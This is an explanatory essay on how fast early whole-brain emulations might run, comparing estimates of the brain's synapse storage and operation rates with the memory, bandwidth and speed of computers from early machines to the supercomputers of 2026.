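# Memory, bandwidth and the speed of early whole-brain emulations

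## What would a computer have to do to run an emulated brain?

Whole-brain emulation would use a computer to reproduce the workings of one particular brain, connection by connection. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposes scanning a brain's structure in detail and building from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human being or any other mammal. Researchers have built partial models of the brains of worms, fish larvae and flies, and a few networks the size of a human brain whose wiring is largely guesswork. Much of the debate concerns whether emulation is possible and when it might arrive. A separate question is how fast the first emulations would run, that is, whether an emulated person would take a second, an hour or a month to do an hour's thinking.

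### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means mimicking a machine by reproducing its low-level functions in software. They use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also matches the internal causes of those results, at a chosen level of detail.

They put this formally. A system has a state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f that also takes in the current input I:

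x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

One system simulates another if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the other if its update rule is also the same, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, so even an excellent model would eventually diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. They also allow the emulation to run at a different speed, so a model that took a week to compute each second of thought could still be a perfect emulation.

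*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions because those are patterns in the text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would answer according to whether it contained the trace of that memory. The diary contains too little information, since many different brains could have produced the same pages.

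The term "digital twin" can blur the distinction between a simulation and an emulation. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model that its builders plan to train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, as The Transmitter reported in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Scanners of that kind cannot pick out single neurons, so the model will be a simulation in the sense used here, however well it predicts brain activity.

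Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that an emulation needs only a database of all the relevant low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which those facts change from one moment to the next. Nobody has to understand how a brain produces thought. The computer's work is fairly ordinary. It has to hold the database in memory while its processors apply the rules to it over and over.

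### Neurons and synapses

The database would mostly describe neurons and synapses. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. When the combined input pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its output fibre to its synapses on other cells. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it fires per second. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, which is called plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for hours or days and probably underlie learning and memory.

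The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to a 2009 study of four male brains, from which one can conclude only that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for estimating an emulation's speed, because the uncertainty about synapses is much larger.

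Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the whole brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, gives a narrower range of 180 to 320 trillion in *Scale of the Human Brain*. Nobody has counted them all, so researchers count the synapses in a small sample of tissue and scale up. The result depends on which sample they chose and what they assumed about the rest of the brain. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, for example, applies a single density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre to the entire cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

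In real tissue, the number of synapses per neuron varies. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published estimates ranging from 1,000 to 30,000. One study in that survey found an average of about 16,000 in one layer of the cortex and about 57,000 in another. Numbers also differ between people and change with learning. The total depends on the counting method too. Each synapse joins two neurons, so Nowinski halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, while someone who counts only incoming synapses would not. The most precise figure, 164 trillion synapses give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. The cortex contains about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head.

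Neurons fire at low rates on average. Recordings from human patients often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, with some cortical neurons reaching 10 to 20 or more during a task. Electrodes can easily miss neurons that seldom fire, so the true average is probably lower. Each spike uses a roughly known amount of energy, so the average rate can also be estimated from the brain's energy consumption. AI Impacts did this in *Neuron firing rates in humans* and got about 0.29 spikes per second across the whole brain, but stressed that the calculation was very rough. Its best guess is between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second, which means that nearly all of the brain's synapses are idle at any given moment.

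### One step of a simple model

The simplest models in common use treat each neuron as a point neuron, a single unit without branches. The standard version is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. It has one changing quantity, its voltage u, which rises or falls with each incoming spike and otherwise leaks back towards a resting value. The computer advances the whole network in small steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, so one biological second (a second of activity in the modelled brain) takes 10,000 steps. With the simplest kind of synapse, the rule for one neuron in one step is:

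u_new = u + (Δt/τ) × (u_rest − u) + w

Here Δt is the length of the step, τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away, and w is the sum of the strengths of the synapses at which a spike has just arrived. Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50, τ is 20 milliseconds and the neuron is at −60. The leak lowers the voltage to −60.05. If three spikes arrive at synapses with strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, the voltage ends the step at −59.65, which is below the threshold, so the neuron does not fire.

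In full, a step goes like this:

1. The processor reads the neuron's voltage from memory, along with any input due to arrive in this step.
2. It sums the inputs and applies the rule.
3. It compares the new voltage with the threshold. Below the threshold, it writes the voltage back to memory and moves on to the next neuron.
4. Above the threshold, it records a spike and resets the voltage.
5. It then looks up the list of synapses that the neuron makes on other neurons. For each entry it reads the target, the strength and the travel time of the spike, and adds the strength to the target's pending input for the right future step.

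Arithmetic dominates only in the second and third items, and there is little of it. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 4 to 40 operations per neuron for each millisecond of biological time. Delivering a spike mostly involves moving data. For example, a neuron might have 10,000 outgoing synapses, each with an entry that uses four bytes for the target and four for the strength (leaving out the travel time for simplicity). For each synapse, the processor must also read and rewrite a four-byte running total at the target. The computer therefore moves 16 bytes to perform one addition, and it does this 10,000 times for a single spike. The running totals are scattered across memory, wherever the targets are stored.

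Many of a spike's target neurons will be on a different machine, because no single processor has room for a human brain. The sending machine must then transmit the spike as a message, which has to arrive before the receiving machine simulates the moment when the spike reaches its target. Plasticity adds memory traffic, because the computer must write changed synapse strengths back as well as read them.

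A faithful emulation would need more than this. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, certain cells other than neurons, hormones and similar influences, accurate neural activity, and changes in the wiring with use. No existing model has all of these. Many researchers prefer compartment models, which divide each neuron into segments with their own voltages and ion channels (the pores that let charge through the membrane). These models need more arithmetic and memory, and nobody yet knows how much of the detail matters. The computer's work would still consist of arithmetic, memory access and messages, but in different proportions.

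### Where the data sits

Running an emulated brain depends on three properties of a computer's memory. Capacity is how many bytes it can hold ready for use. Bandwidth is how many bytes per second a processor can read from it or write to it. Latency is the delay before requested data arrives, however small the request. High bandwidth does not guarantee low latency. For example, a lorry full of hard drives can deliver a huge amount of data per second of travel, but none of it is available until the lorry arrives. The speed of a program that reads long unbroken stretches of memory depends mainly on bandwidth. A program that jumps between unpredictable addresses, as spike delivery does, can spend much of its time waiting for data unless it keeps many requests in progress at once.

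Engineers cannot build a memory that is large, fast and cheap, so computers use several kinds. The delays below are order-of-magnitude figures, and the last column compares them with the 0.1 milliseconds in which a computer must finish each step to keep up with a living brain.

| Memory | What it is | Typical delay | Share of a 0.1 ms step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM | Circuits on the processor itself, using several transistors for each bit; very fast, small and expensive | nanoseconds | about 1/100,000 |
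| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor, joined to it by thousands of wires | hundreds of nanoseconds | a few thousandths |
| Ordinary DRAM | Separate chips storing each bit as a small electric charge; larger and cheaper | about 100 nanoseconds | about 1/1,000 |
| Disk | Flash drives or spinning magnetic discs; by far the cheapest per byte | 0.1 ms (flash) to 10 ms (spinning) | 1 to 100 whole steps |

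HBM's wide connection gives it far more bandwidth than ordinary DRAM, which is why makers of AI chips pay for it, but its latency is no better. Disks could hold a brain's synapses cheaply, but an emulation that had to fetch them from disk as spikes occurred would immediately fall behind.

The interconnect is the network that carries messages between machines, and it has its own bandwidth and latency. It tends to become a bigger problem as a computer grows. Doubling the number of processors doubles the arithmetic available but more than doubles the number of links needed to keep them all in quick contact, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain.

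### Speed, and three ratios that people confuse

The slowdown factor is the time a computer takes divided by the biological time it produces. A factor of 1 is real time, 100 is a hundred times slower than a living brain, and anything below 1 is faster than life. Schons describes a human-sized network, run on 14,000 graphics processors at Fudan University in China, that managed 1/120th of real speed. That is a slowdown factor of 120, at which five minutes of brain activity take ten hours. (The team extrapolated the wiring from a brain scan, so the run tested the hardware and was not an emulation of anybody.)

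People arguing about whether emulations would be slow often cite "the ratio of computing to memory", which can mean at least three different quantities. Suppose a machine holds 100 gigabytes, reads 1 terabyte per second and performs 100 trillion operations per second.

The computer would have to perform 1,000 operations per second for each byte it stores. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the inverse ratio, bytes divided by operations per second. This gives a time constant, the time the computer needs to perform one operation for every byte it stores, which here is a thousandth of a second.

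The machine's bandwidth per byte stored is 10 per second. This is the memory pass rate, the number of times a second that the machine can read everything it holds. Replacing the processor with one ten times as fast, without changing the memory, raises operations per byte stored to 10,000 per second but leaves the pass rate at 10. A program that must read all of memory at every step will take ten steps a second with either processor, so judging by operations alone would overstate the faster processor's speed on this program tenfold.

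The relative price of computing and memory is what a buyer pays for one more operation per second compared with one more byte. If memory is cheap and computing is expensive, a person might be able to afford to store an emulated mind and run it slowly, but not to run it at full speed. Cheaper memory chips do not raise the pass rate of an existing machine, however. A buyer can also spread one brain over more machines, each with its own memory and bandwidth, but the interconnect then matters more.

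### Why the answer is not obvious

The speed of an emulated brain depends on how quickly a computer can fetch hundreds of trillions of synapses from memory, as well as on how fast its circuits switch. Neurons rarely fire more than a couple of hundred times a second, while electronic circuits switch billions of times a second, which suggests that emulated minds would be extremely fast. But the first computer with enough memory to store an emulated human brain might not be able to read that memory nearly often enough. Published predictions accordingly range from minds far slower than ours to minds a million times faster.

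"Early emulations" here means the first to work at human scale, on whatever hardware is then available. Whether they would run far slower than people depends on how much computation a brain does for each byte needed to describe it, and how much computers can do for each byte of memory.

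## How much speed per byte does a brain use, and how much would its emulation need?

A brain also has a time constant, if one counts what its synapses store as bytes and what they do as operations. In a survey of published estimates, Sandberg and Bostrom list Hans Moravec's figures as 8 × 10^14 bits of memory (100 trillion bytes) and 100 trillion instructions per second. These figures give a time constant of one second, meaning that the brain performs about one operation per second for every byte it holds. Moravec thought this was roughly true of computers as well. Both figures are rough, and later work has revised the speed estimate much more than the memory estimate.

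### How much a synapse stores

Moravec's memory figure amounts to one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. A byte can take 256 values, so a synapse could fill one only if it had 256 distinguishable strengths. The evidence points to fewer. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a 2015 estimate by Bartol and colleagues of 4.7 bits or more per synapse, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths, and other work suggesting that some synapses have only two.

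Theoretical estimates are lower still. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, models of associative memory, in which a network stores patterns and recalls them from fragments, hold slightly less than one bit per synapse. Models of Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, hold about a quarter of a bit. These estimates are compatible with Bartol's, because the number of strengths a synapse can have limits what that synapse can record, whereas the theoretical estimates are of how much a whole network can recall once its stored patterns interfere with each other.

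At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Allowing a whole byte per synapse multiplies these totals by only 1.7, so the tenfold uncertainty about the number of synapses matters far more.

Psychology gives a far smaller figure. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from experiments on memory, that people learn about two bits per second while awake. That comes to 1.5 billion bits in a lifetime, or less than 200 megabytes. An emulation could not get by with so little memory, because nobody knows which features of which synapses carry a person's memories, so it would have to store all of those features.

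### How many operations would match a brain

Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task as well as a human brain, given the right software. He concluded that 10^15 (a million billion) is more likely than not enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10%. His estimates allow for any program that performs as well as a brain, even if it works very differently inside, so they are not estimates for an emulation.

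Carlsmith's main method is to count spikes. If 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one operation, an addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per arrival, partly to cover the way ion channels open and close over the following milliseconds. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

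Updating neurons can add substantially to the computation, even though synapses outnumber them by thousands to one. A program typically has to check at every timestep whether each neuron fires, while a spike reaches a given synapse only about once a second or less. A fairly simple neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 per second for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the ion currents through the cell membrane, takes 1,200 per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^17 per second for the same number of neurons. Carlsmith thinks that is probably more than the brain's tasks require.

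The high end of his range comes from an artificial neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to reproduce the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that the network uses about 10 million operations per simulated millisecond, which scales up to 10^21 per second for a brain. He gives this estimate little weight because a smaller network might have been enough.

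Physics sets a rough upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Treating this as a limit on operations assumes that a single operation can replace whatever the brain accomplishes with each erasure. Carlsmith finds that assumption plausible but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

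Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He judged from robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations. The retina has a million output fibres, each carrying ten detections per second, so it would need a billion calculations per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large. Modern neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec allowed. These networks may be larger than necessary, but the retina also does more than detect edges and movement.

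The time constant depends even on the unit used to measure speed. Grace (2015) used a relationship found in real computers to convert Moravec's 100 trillion instructions per second into about 3 × 10^13 arithmetic operations per second. That conversion alone lengthens Moravec's time constant from one second to about three.

Carlsmith assumes throughout that the computer has as much memory and bandwidth as it can use. He illustrates what this leaves out by comparing the brain with the V100, a graphics processor that performs about 10^14 operations per second and holds about 30 gigabytes. Ten V100s would supply his 10^15 operations per second, but storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 of them.

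### Memory that acts where it sits

A brain stores its memories in the synapses that use them, so it never has to fetch them from elsewhere. When a spike reaches a synapse, the sending cell releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving cell. The resulting voltage change depends partly on how much chemical the sender releases and how many receptors the receiver has. Those physical features are the synapse's stored strength, so a single event both reads the memory and uses it. When a synapse grows stronger by gaining receptors, the memory is updated in place.

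No shared channel limits how many synapses can act at once, so the brain has nothing like a memory pass rate. Energy does limit their activity. According to Carlsmith, Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second from each cortical neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Spikes still have to travel between neurons, and AI Impacts estimated this traffic in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The unit comes from a supercomputer benchmark. A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points joined by links called edges, and the benchmark times a computer as it searches outwards from one point along every edge of an enormous random graph. The search involves little arithmetic and a great many jumps around memory. To apply the unit to a brain, AI Impacts treats neurons as points, synapses as edges, and each spike crossing a synapse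 as one traversal:

TEPS = synapses × spikes per second = (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14

The brain's estimated traffic is 18 to 640 trillion traversals per second. The best computer on the benchmark in November 2014 managed about 23 trillion. The comparison is loose, since the benchmark's points have 32 links on average and neurons have thousands. The estimate also assumes that busy neurons have no more synapses than quiet ones. If they have more, the true traffic is higher. AI Impacts suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate every connection and spike.

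On these figures the average synapse acts between once every ten seconds and twice a second. This yields the brain's time constant directly, because the number of synapses appears in both the memory and the speed and cancels out:

time constant = bytes per synapse ÷ (uses per second × operations per use)

With one byte per synapse and one operation per use, memory divided by speed is 0.5 to 10 seconds, a range that includes Moravec's one second. If each use takes 100 operations, this falls to 0.005 to 0.1 seconds. Dividing 10^14 to 10^15 bytes by Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second gives 0.1 to 1 second, while dividing by his 10^21 gives a millionth of a second or less. These last two results combine a brain's memory with the speed of a program that might have no synapses, so they show only the rough scale.

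### What an emulation has to add

In a brain, the path of a nerve fibre determines which cell a spike will reach. A computer has to store that destination, and identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, about eight times the information in a synapse's strength. John Fiala's 2007 estimate, which Sandberg and Bostrom include in their survey, allows 128 bits per synapse, of which 120 are labels: 48 identify the synapse and 36 identify each of the two neurons it joins. The other 8 bits record the synapse's state.

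Sandberg and Bostrom assume a smaller entry of eight bytes per synapse, four for the connection and four for its changing state. Four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion targets, so each machine in a large computer would have to number its neurons separately. Storing 10^15 synapses this way would take 8,000 terabytes, nearly 14 times what the same synapses hold at 4.7 bits each.

An emulation may also do work that a brain does not. A fully time-driven simulation updates every element at every step, including synapses where no spike has arrived. With 1,000 steps per second and one spike per second at each synapse, 999 out of 1,000 synapse updates occur without a spike.

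Sandberg and Bostrom tabulated the storage and processing a human emulation would need at increasing levels of biological detail. The last column here divides their storage estimates by their processing estimates.

| What the emulation models | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Time constant (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons (level 3) | 50 | 10^15 | 0.05 |
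| Spiking neurons and their connections (level 4) | 8,000 | 10^18 | 0.008 |
| Compartments and ion channels (level 5) | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10^-6 |
| Small molecules used in metabolism (level 6) | 10^6 | 10^25 | 10^-7 |
| Proteins (level 7) | 10^7 | 10^26 | 10^-7 |
| States of protein complexes (level 8) | 10^8 | 10^27 | 10^-7 |
| Locations of protein complexes (level 9) | 10^9 | 10^30 | 10^-9 |
| Single molecules (level 10) | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^-17 |

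The largest change among the practical options is from the spiking network to the compartment model. Storage rises by only a quarter, because an accurate compartment model needs roughly one compartment per synapse, so it has about as many elements as the spiking network has connections. Processing rises 10,000-fold, because the model must calculate the ion channels in each compartment and use shorter timesteps.

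Part of that jump comes from an arithmetic error. For the spiking network, the table lists 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps per second. These multiply to 10^19 operations per second, but the table gives 10^18, an inconsistency Carlsmith also noticed. The corrected time constant is 0.0008 seconds. For the compartment model, Sandberg and Bostrom write that each compartment needs 1,000 operations per millisecond, but their total makes sense only if it needs that many every tenth of a millisecond. Read literally, their figure gives a total requirement of 10^21 operations per second and a time constant of 10^-5 seconds. With both changes, the gap between the two time constants shrinks from 8,000-fold to 80-fold, so the compartment model still needs far more operations per byte.

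The time constants for levels 6 to 8 are identical because Sandberg and Bostrom assign every variable at those levels one byte, 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps per second. The match therefore reflects their assumptions and isn't evidence about biology.

### Simple emulations strain memory, detailed ones arithmetic

The example machine has 100 gigabytes of memory and performs 100 trillion operations per second, so its time constant is 0.001 seconds. Holding the spiking network would take 80,000 of these machines, which together would perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. That is eight times the table's requirement and almost enough for the corrected figure, so buying enough memory for the spiking network would also provide most or all of the speed it needs. The compartment model would fit on 100,000 machines, but their 10^19 operations per second would be too few by a factor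 of 1,000, or 100 on the literal reading.

The two models also use memory bandwidth differently. To update one connection in the spiking network, a processor reads eight bytes and performs ten operations. To update one compartment, it reads ten bytes and performs 1,000 operations, by the table's total. The example machine reads a trillion bytes per second and can perform 100 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If it had to read everything again at each step, its arithmetic circuits would be idle almost 99% of the time when running the spiking network, while the compartment model could keep them fully busy.

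Better software makes the simple emulation lean on memory even more. A program need not touch a synapse until a spike arrives, as in the earlier point-neuron example and in a 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that Carlsmith describes. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the cost of simulating one biological second this way:

cost = c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

With N = 100 billion neurons, a timestep dt of 0.1 milliseconds, a firing rate F of one spike per second and p = 10,000 synapses per neuron, the program makes 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 spike deliveries per second. If updating one neuron takes five operations (c_U = 5) and delivering one spike to one synapse takes one (c_P = 1), the total is 6 × 10^15 operations per second. Dividing the same 8,000 terabytes by this rate gives a time constant of 1.3 seconds, which is more than 1,000 times longer than the corrected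 figure from the table and very close to Moravec's.

This works only if the program can skip the time between spikes. Many synapses have short-lived states that fade after each spike, and for simple models of the fading, a program can calculate the whole change when the next spike arrives. If synapses turn out to interact continuously with their surroundings, the program would have to keep updating idle synapses, and the time constant would drop back towards a thousandth of a second.

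### How far the inputs could move the ratio

The number of synapses strongly affects the size of the computer, but it has almost no effect on the time constant when synapses account for most of both the storage and the work. The number of bytes per synapse matters more. Fiala's 16 bytes would double the time constant of the eight-byte scheme, and good compression would shorten it. The storage estimate for the compartment model is probably too low, since the table includes ten bytes for changing quantities and none for fixed properties or connections to neighbouring compartments. Adding those might double the storage.

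Sandberg and Bostrom think that a synapse probably needs a handful of changing quantities, though some models track more than 30 substances. Tracking more quantities usually takes more arithmetic, but not always in proportion. Kaplanis and colleagues gave each synapse in an artificial network 30 additional variables, most of which matter for long-term memory. According to Carlsmith, who was unsure of the details, the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. At one byte each, 30 variables would make an eight-byte entry almost five times as large, so the time constant would grow two- or threefold. Detail that changes slowly can therefore add more to memory than to arithmetic. Ion channels change within milliseconds, so they add more to arithmetic than to memory.

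The timestep could have a larger effect. Some researchers get useful results from simple model neurons with steps of one millisecond, but Carlsmith cites work in which networks of such neurons synchronised correctly only with steps of about 0.001 milliseconds. A program that updates everything at each step would need a thousand times as many operations with the shorter step, for the same memory. The firing rate matters mainly for programs that process synapses only when spikes arrive. Across AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the number of spike deliveries varies twentyfold, but the time constant of 1.3 seconds varies only between 1 and 1.6 seconds, because neuron updates make up most of the work.

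The level of detail matters more than all of these. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, the consensus was that an emulation would need something between a spiking network and a model of the cell's metabolism, though Carlsmith warns that the choice of attendees probably influenced the result. In the table, those two levels have time constants of 0.008 and 10^-7 seconds, an 80,000-fold range. To narrow it, Carlsmith proposes simulating the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour across many situations, then removing detail until the simulation no longer does so. When he wrote in 2020, nobody had managed the first step.

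## How much speed per byte do computers have, and how has that changed?

For the first half-century of electronic computing, memory and speed grew together. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, noted that the earliest machines had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations per second. For the largest supercomputers, both figures were a billion in 1990 and a trillion in 1998. The time constant therefore stayed near one second, or one megabyte for every million instructions per second, while memory and speed each grew by a factor of several hundred million.

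Other engineers worked to the same ratio. In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed rules of thumb for a balanced machine, including about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. Gray and Shenoy (2000), in *Rules of Thumb in Data Engineering*, re-examined these rules 35 years later and found they needed only slight revision, mainly because computers had come to use more memory.

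### Why the ratio stayed near one second

Moravec's explanation was that customers spent their next dollar on speed or memory, whichever would help more, and this kept bringing new generations of computers back towards a time constant of one second. Apple's first Macintosh, from 1984, ran half a million instructions per second and had an eighth of a megabyte of memory, so its time constant was a quarter of a second. People considered it very fast, but it could run only small programs. Apple then sold machines of the same speed with more memory. With half a megabyte (a time constant of one second), larger programs ran tolerably well. With one megabyte (two seconds) the machine was almost slow, and with four megabytes (eight seconds) it was unbearable.

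This works only if somebody is waiting at the machine and the program uses most of its memory. Moravec knew of exceptions. Audio and video processors and the controllers of fast aircraft had far more speed per byte, while time-lapse security cameras and data libraries had far less.

Moravec's estimates for the brain also give a ratio of one second. He thought computers have the same ratio because people configure them to respond at a human pace, not because of a law of nature.

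The match is weaker than it looks, because Moravec's two estimates describe different programs. The memory estimate covers every synapse, but the speed estimate allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. He thought this was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He meant the figure for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. In *Power and Presence* (1998), from the same book, he rates animals and machines by the smallest computer that could mimic their behaviour, which would be simulation rather than emulation.

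The efficient spiking network, with its time constant of 1.3 seconds, needs 80 times as much memory and 60 times as many operations as Moravec allowed, so its agreement with his ratio is largely a coincidence.

### Bostrom's case for ignoring memory

Ten years before his report with Sandberg, Nick Bostrom used the constant ratio of memory to speed to argue that speed, rather than memory, was the critical requirement for brain simulation. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) counts 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, assumes that every synapse carries 100 signals per second of about five bits, and puts the total at 10^17 operations per second. Storing one byte per synapse would take only 5 × 10^14 bytes. A computer with the customary byte per operation per second would have 10^17 bytes by the time it was fast enough, 200 times as many as it needed.

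If programs could imitate groups of a thousand neurons, as Moravec expected, they would need a thousandth of the speed, and memory would become the harder requirement to meet. Bostrom considered this, but argued that the same shortcut would probably also reduce the memory needed by a factor of at least ten. His argument is reasonable for a program that only has to match human abilities, but an emulation cannot take the shortcut because it has to keep track of individual neurons and synapses.

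The weakest input is the rate of 100 signals per second, which is 50 to 1,000 times AI Impacts' estimate of average firing rates. At one signal per second, a one-byte synapse needs about one operation per second for each byte. Computers in 1998 had that ratio, so neither speed nor memory would have been the bottleneck. With eight bytes per synapse and the work of updating neurons included, the requirement becomes the 1.3 seconds above, so a computer of the right speed would have had slightly too little memory.

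So Bostrom's conclusion was already doubtful for simple spiking networks, even if computers had kept their old ratio.

### How the constant broke

Computers did not keep the same speed per byte. The table shows four successive versions of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer for climate and earth science, alongside the two fastest machines in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers.

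| Computer | Peak operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Time constant (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator, first version | 4.1 × 10^13 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Earth Simulator, second version | 1.3 × 10^14 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Earth Simulator, third version | 1.3 × 10^15 | 320 | 0.25 |
| Earth Simulator, fourth version | 2.0 × 10^16 | 610 | 0.03 |
| El Capitan (United States) | 2.9 × 10^18 | 6,300 | 0.002 |
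| LineShine (China) | 2.7 × 10^18 | 13,000 | 0.005 |

The Earth Simulator figures come from four pages by its operator, JAMSTEC: *System Configuration*, *Earth Simulator(ES2) System Overview*, *Hardware* and *System Overview*. El Capitan's speed and memory come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs it. LineShine's peak speed comes from TOP500 (2026). Its memory is calculated by multiplying 45,360 processors by 288 gigabytes each. The processor count is derived from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), which gives 13,789,440 cores at 304 per processor.

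Zanichelli and colleagues compared the Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan and found that El Capitan had 42,400 times as much processing power but only 540 times as much memory. They compared the older machine's theoretical peak with the newer one's measured speed, which understates the change. Comparing peak with peak gives about 70,000 times the speed and about 600 times the memory, so the time constant fell more than a hundredfold in two decades.

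The time constant did not fall steadily. The third Earth Simulator has about ten times the speed of the second and 16 times the memory, which returned its time constant to that of the first. Designers could evidently still build a machine with the old ratio of memory to speed if they were willing to pay for the memory. LineShine also has about twice as much memory for its speed as El Capitan, though most of that memory is slower.

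These time constants are based on operations on 64-bit numbers, the standard for scientific work. El Capitan can do 1.8 × 10^19 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which would reduce its time constant to about 0.0003 seconds. Grace's conversion to arithmetic operations raises Moravec's figure from one second to about three, so the time constant has probably fallen somewhat more since 1998 than the table shows.

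Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the speed he wanted, 10^17 operations per second, between 2015 and 2024, and they did. El Capitan, which led the TOP500 list in November 2024, has a peak speed 29 times as high. That is almost 500 times the 6 × 10^15 operations per second that the efficient spiking network needs, but El Capitan's memory would hold only about four fifths of that network.

For compartment models, Bostrom is still right. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, such a model would need about 1.6 times El Capitan's memory and 3,500 times its speed.

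### The memory wall

Processor speed has also grown faster than the rate at which memory can supply data. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, over 20 years, the peak speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Compounded over the 20 years, speed grew about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. A processor at the end of the period could therefore do about 600 times as many operations as one at the start in the time it took to read one byte from DRAM.

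Some engineers foresaw this. In 1990 John Ousterhout concluded from tests of operating systems that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995. Their argument concerns the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the processor is likely to need. If a program finds 80% of its data in the cache, it has to fetch one item in five from DRAM. When a fetch takes longer than five processor cycles, the fetches determine how long the program takes, and a faster processor would only spend more of its time waiting.

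Fetches now take far longer than five cycles. AMD says its MI300A, the processor in El Capitan, runs at up to 2.1 billion cycles per second. At that speed, a delay of 100 nanoseconds lasts 210 cycles. A program can hide this delay by keeping many requests in progress, but only if the data it needs can be determined in advance and the requests do not exceed the memory's bandwidth. Gholami and colleagues note that latency has been even harder to improve than bandwidth.

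How much the memory wall matters depends on how often a program reuses the data it fetches. The usual measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. Gholami and colleagues compared two language models of similar size on the same processor. BERT-Base handles a whole passage at once, so it can fetch each parameter once and use it for many words. GPT-2 produces text one piece at a time and has to read its parameters again for each piece. GPT-2 took much longer, although both models needed about the same amount of arithmetic.

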